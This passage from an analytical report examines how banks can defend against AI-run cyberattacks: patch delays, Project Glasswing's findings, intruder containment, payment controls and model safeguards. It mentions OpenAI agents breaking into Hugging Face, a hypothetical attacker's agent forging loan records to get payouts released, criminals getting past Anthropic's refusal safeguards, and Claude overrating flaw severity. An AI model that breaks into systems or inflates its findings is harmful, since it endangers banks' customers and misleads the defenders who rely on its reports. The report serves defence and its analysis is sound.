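Existing rules partly address this problem. DORA requires banks to have exit plans for technology services that support critical functions, so a bank that depends on an AI model for such work should know how it would manage without the model. But a second supplier may be subject to the same government. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with US officials. A European bank that had lost Fable 5 could still use OpenAI's older GPT-5.5, but it could not count on getting the newest model. Open-weight models avoid this problem, though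 the leading ones were several months behind.

The ESRB wants the EU and its member states to have timely access to new frontier models. It warned that access for only some institutions or countries would fragment the EU's single market in finance and make it less liquid. The European Commission plans to build its own capacity to evaluate models in 2027 and to create a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity. These would help Europeans judge foreign models, but would not prevent another government from withdrawing them.

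## Can banks' defences keep up?

Large banks can probably keep up with AI-run attacks for now, at considerable expense. Many small lenders will need help from their software suppliers and from bigger banks. Fixing software flaws is the weakest part of the defence, because AI now finds them much faster than people can fix them. Banks have a better chance of containing an intruder, or of holding a payment before the money leaves.

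### Why a bank cannot patch at once

When a bank learns of a flaw in a supplier's program, it has to wait for the supplier to write a patch before the bank can test it. Suppose Larkfield Savings keeps its ledger in a thirty-year-old program that also feeds its app, its cash machines and its payment software. A patch that slightly changes the ledger's output could hide customers' balances or make the bank send payments twice. Larkfield's engineers first install the patch on a copy of the system, run past payments through it and compare the results. They also need an hour when they can switch the ledger off, and a way to restore the old version if the new one fails.

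Some old programs get no patches because their makers have stopped supporting them. Larkfield would have to replace such a program, which can take years, or put other defences around it.

Companies were falling behind before Mythos Preview appeared. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of flaws that attackers have exploited, which should be the most urgent to fix. Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations and found that they had fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws on this list in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, according to CyberScoop. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Part of the reason is that organisations had more to fix. IT Brew's *By the numbers* reports that the median organisation had 16 listed flaws to patch, up from 11.

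A delay of 43 days is dangerous when attackers often start using a published exploit within two days. But these figures cover every industry, and banks may do better than average. CPO Magazine points out that the figures also predate the recent surge in flaws found by AI.

Some suppliers now issue patches more often. Oracle, whose databases many banks use, has moved from quarterly to monthly patches, according to The Next Web. FIS, which sells core software to banks, has also begun monthly patches and is more than doubling its security spending (Wong, 2026, *FIS rolls out monthly security patches as Mythos exposes hidden flaws*). Customers get fixes sooner, but a bank that used to test four rounds of patches a year from one supplier must now test twelve.

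### What banks found through Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations its strongest hacking models so that they can repair their software before criminals get similar ones. It began on 7 April 2026 with about 50 partners. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank at first, according to S&P Global, but by May Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley also had access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to include British institutions.

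In June, Anthropic announced about 150 more members of Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The New York Stock Exchange and the payment messaging network Swift were among the organisations that gained access, according to Crisanto and colleagues. Anthropic also invited Fifth Third, a US regional bank (PYMNTS, *Fifth Third Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, 2026).

The best account of what the banks found is Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources. One said Mythos was finding several hundred to several thousand flaws of low to moderate severity. Several said it was expert at chaining such flaws together into a serious one. Chaining undermines the usual practice of fixing the worst flaws within days and leaving minor ones for weeks. If three minor flaws together open a route to the payment system,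 the bank has to fix at least one of them quickly. Banks were patching some flaws in days that they might previously have left for weeks, and expected to take systems offline more often.

The work needs many people. *Bank Of America Engages Contractors To Address Software Weaknesses* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the bank brought in about 1,000 contractors to join some 3,000 technical staff already making repairs. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said the bank had spent hundreds of millions of dollars in a quarter, but *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws* (Kobie, 2026) notes that this sum also covers work on money-laundering controls. The cost of the AI-related repairs alone is not public.

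Across all industries, Glasswing's members verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic based this figure on a survey that only some members answered, and it thinks the true impact is at least five times larger. It has not published a figure for banks or said how many of the 129,000 flaws have been fixed.

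### The gap between finding and fixing

Outsiders can check only the flaws that Anthropic itself finds in open-source software, which banks use heavily. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 of these flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain the software, and knew of patches for 629, or about one in eight. Its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in total, most of which had not yet been checked by a person.

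VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports even fewer fixes, 217, and calls the result a "staggering failure". VulnCheck counted only the entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed. The ledger withholds a flaw's details until a waiting period ends, which may explain much of the difference. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, treats the 217 fixes as the whole project's outcome, but Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and quietly patch in their own products.

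The timing also makes the repair rate look worse than it is. The ledger grew from 2,736 entries in September to 7,349 in November, so many maintainers had received their reports only weeks earlier, and the customary deadline is 90 days. Still, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that some maintainers have asked the company to slow down because they can't write patches fast enough.

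Many reported flaws also turn out to be less serious than the AI predicted. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. The maintainers of curl rejected 19 of 34 reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service and had confirmed only six, all of low severity. A bank that followed the model's ratings would use some of its limited engineering time on less urgent repairs.

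VulnCheck thinks the backlog is risky because other people can find the same flaws while the reports wait. It cites a rise in duplicate findings from 2 to more than 1,600 in two months. Anthropic gives a less worrying explanation in *About this dashboard* (2026), saying that many were duplicates of its own other findings. Garrity had earlier counted 18 flaws that maintainers patched before Anthropic reported them, which is better evidence for VulnCheck's concern, though the number is small. So far, attackers are known to have exploited only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic.

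Organisations that control their own code repair it much faster. Using Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser. Companies using Claude Security, a scanning product built on a weaker public model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A large bank that writes much of its own software might get similar results, but it would still have to review the repairs because, as The Hacker News notes, AI-written patches can introduce new flaws.

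### Containing an intruder

A bank with thousands of unrepaired flaws has to expect someone to get in. The next defences therefore limit what intruders can do with the first machine or password they obtain. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity. Network separation prevents a web server from connecting to the ledger. Limits on privileges give each employee and program only the access the job requires. CERT-In's *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026) recommends all three but contains no measurements of how well they work against agents.

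The evidence comes mostly from real attacks. Login requirements, patches and closed ports stopped some of the attempts reported in 2026. Crisanto and colleagues judge that standard controls, including network separation and regular replacement of passwords and keys, could have dealt with many of the weaknesses behind the Mexican breach. They made that judgement in hindsight, and nobody can rerun the attack to check it. Ordinary protections also stopped most of Mythos Preview's exploits in tests, but no published test has set an AI agent against a bank's defenders.

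The Marimo intrusion suggests that limiting how long credentials last would also help. The intruder waited about 48 minutes before using the stolen cloud credentials, so they would have been useless if they had expired after half an hour. An attacker who knew about the limit might have moved faster, but would also have had less time to plan.

These defences give the bank time, but it still has to notice the intruder, who may reach a second machine within half an hour. A large bank may receive thousands of alerts a day, most of them harmless, and AI can sort through them. Hugging Face used AI to detect a break-in by OpenAI's agents and to analyse more than 17,000 events in hours rather than days, according to Crisanto and colleagues. This is a single case, and the comparison with days is Hugging Face's own estimate. Analysis that takes hours is too slow to confine a fast intruder to one machine,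 but it helps a bank find every account and server the intruder reached.

To react within minutes, a bank has to let software act before anyone has read the alert. That is reasonable for an employee's laptop, since disconnecting it by mistake interrupts one person's work for an hour, but disconnecting the payment server by mistake could stop wages from arriving. CERT-In recommends human approval for critical actions, which is sensible only if someone with the authority to decide can be reached at any hour. A bank should decide in advance which machines software may isolate on its own, and whom to contact for approval to isolate the others.

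### Checks on the money itself

A thief who gets past all of these defences still has to make a payment. Controls at this stage have an important advantage because they don't require the bank to know how he got in or whether he used AI.

Larkfield can guard against thefts that rely on altered records, like some of those in India, by confirming any change of bank details with the supplier, using a phone number it had before the request arrived. Someone other than the person who entered the change should confirm it, and the number should come from a record that the intruder can't edit. Banks in Britain and the EU also compare the name on a payment with the name on the receiving account. This catches many wrong accounts, but may miss one that a thief has opened in a similar name.

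Limits and delays help when a false payment looks genuine. Larkfield could wait three days before paying a new account for the first time, or cap the total it sends to new recipients in a day. British law lets banks hold a payment for up to four business days if they have good reason to suspect fraud. Delays are harder for a lender that promises customers a loan within minutes, because nearly all its recipients are new.

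Suppose an intruder takes control of Larkfield's payment software on a Saturday night and orders 80 loan payouts of $10,000 each, $800,000 in all. The software accepts the orders, but only a release system can send the money, and that system runs on a separate network with its own staff accounts. The release system sends a payout only if the loan-approval system contains a matching loan. At weekends it also sends no more than $100,000 in total to new recipients unless a duty officer approves the rest.

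The release system finds no matching loans, holds all 80 payments and alerts the officer. Larkfield loses nothing.

Now suppose the intruder's agent reads the error, works out the cause and also breaks into the loan-approval system, where it enters 80 false loans. The first ten payments go out, and the weekend limit stops the other 70. Larkfield loses at most $100,000, provided the officer phones some of the supposed borrowers before approving anything. The drawback is that some genuine borrowers may have to wait until Monday.

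This protection fails if one administrator's password opens every system, or if the intruder can raise the limit. It works best when another institution runs the check. The thieves at Bangladesh Bank had no control over the New York Fed, which held back most of their instructions.

Reconciliation can limit a theft in progress if the bank does it often enough. Keerthana Finserve lost 7.9 crore rupees within an hour. If the money left at a steady rate, comparing payments with approved loans every 15 minutes would have revealed the theft after about 2 crore had gone. Someone must then be available to stop further payments, and the thieves who robbed Spandana struck on a Sunday. A small lender that can't staff an office all weekend could still have its software suspend payouts when the records don't match.

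There is little evidence that AI improves these controls. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped one partner bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. The company doesn't name the bank or explain what the model detected, and calling the customer on a known number might also have stopped the transfer. No one has published a comparison of losses at banks with and without the controls described here, so the case for the controls is based on how the known thefts worked.

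### What account bans can do

AI developers can also act against attackers by refusing their requests and closing their accounts. Anthropic banned 832 accounts in a year. Investigating an account can reveal victims who don't yet know they have an intruder, as it did in the GTG-1002 espionage case. But Anthropic took weeks to detect that campaign and close its accounts, while the thieves in India needed only hours for their theft.

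Safeguards that make an AI model refuse requests can stop an attack earlier. In a test that The Hacker News describes, Anthropic's safeguards blocked all 50 simulated attack tasks at the first prompt for ordinary users of Claude Opus 5.5. Without safeguards, the model completed 34. The safeguards also hinder defenders, so Anthropic now relaxes them for security teams whose identity it has checked. Teams with basic access can analyse malicious software and investigate incidents, but the safeguards still blocked 46 of the 50 tasks at that level. They blocked none for authorised testers at the next level. These are Anthropic's own results on a fixed set of tasks, and determined criminals have got past its safeguards before.

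No developer can ban someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine. Bans therefore push attackers, probably including knaithe, towards models some months behind the best. This protects a well-defended bank, where the difference in skill may decide whether an attack succeeds, more than it protects a lender that has left a test system open to the internet. The protection is also temporary, because open-weight models will probably match today's best models before many banks have replaced their oldest software.

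### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

Several bankers think AI helps attackers before it helps defenders. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, has acknowledged that AI is widening companies' exposure before they can use it to protect themselves, according to Quartz (2026). Bank of America's Moynihan spoke of "a big change in the amount of work" in Bloomberg's *BofA's Moynihan Joins Bank CEOs Warning About Mythos AI Risks* (2026). Both banks had early access to Mythos Preview, so they knew better than most how many flaws it was finding. Nitin Seth told Reuters that "much of bank defense still operates at human speed", but he runs Incedo, a technology firm that sells AI services and would profit if banks agreed.

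JPMorgan's chief information officer, Lori Beer, put it more mildly in October, calling this an important time for "appropriately balancing risk and innovation" (Holland, 2026, *JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs underscore security in AI plans*).

Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher, doubts that the danger is as great as Anthropic suggested, because attackers have used so few of the flaws its models found. That is a fair reason to doubt predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weaker evidence about the future, since Anthropic keeps most of its findings secret until someone has fixed them. Anthropic expects a dangerous period in which people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly, followed by one in which developers catch most flaws before releasing their software. It has a commercial interest in this forecast because it sells tools for both periods, but the order it predicts is plausible.

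Whether the bank or the attacker has the advantage probably depends on the stage of the attack. A bank can search its own source code, which outsiders usually can't see, so it should find flaws at least as well as an attacker using the same model. Attackers have the edge in acting on the flaws they find, because a failed exploit costs them a few dollars and they can try again at once, whereas a failed patch can shut a bank. Once an intruder is inside, the bank regains some advantage because it designed the network and can require approvals that an attacker can't get by computing faster.

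### Small banks

Small banks have fewer of these advantages, partly because of cost. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token as Anthropic's best public model at the time. A small bank could afford one search costing several thousand dollars, but would find it much harder to pay for constant searches and for people who can interpret the results. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Reuters that his team spent "a solid entire weekend" working out how to use the model before looking for any flaws.

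Lack of access to Mythos may matter less than it seems. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security specialist Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Anthropic agrees that public models can find large numbers of flaws. Big banks have also been sharing what they learn with smaller ones. A warning about a flaw in a common product helps everyone who runs it, but it can't reveal a mistake in how a small lender set up its own server.

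Many small banks also run software that they did not write and cannot repair, so they depend on suppliers such as FIS. This can help them, because one good patch can protect hundreds of banks. But each bank still has to install it, and a small technology team that now receives patches every month may fall further behind.

The most realistic improvements for such a bank are the cheap ones. It can take test systems off the internet, require a second proof of identity for every login, and ask the larger bank that sends payments on its behalf to enforce a limit on weekend payments. That limit would still work even if an intruder controlled every computer the small bank owned.
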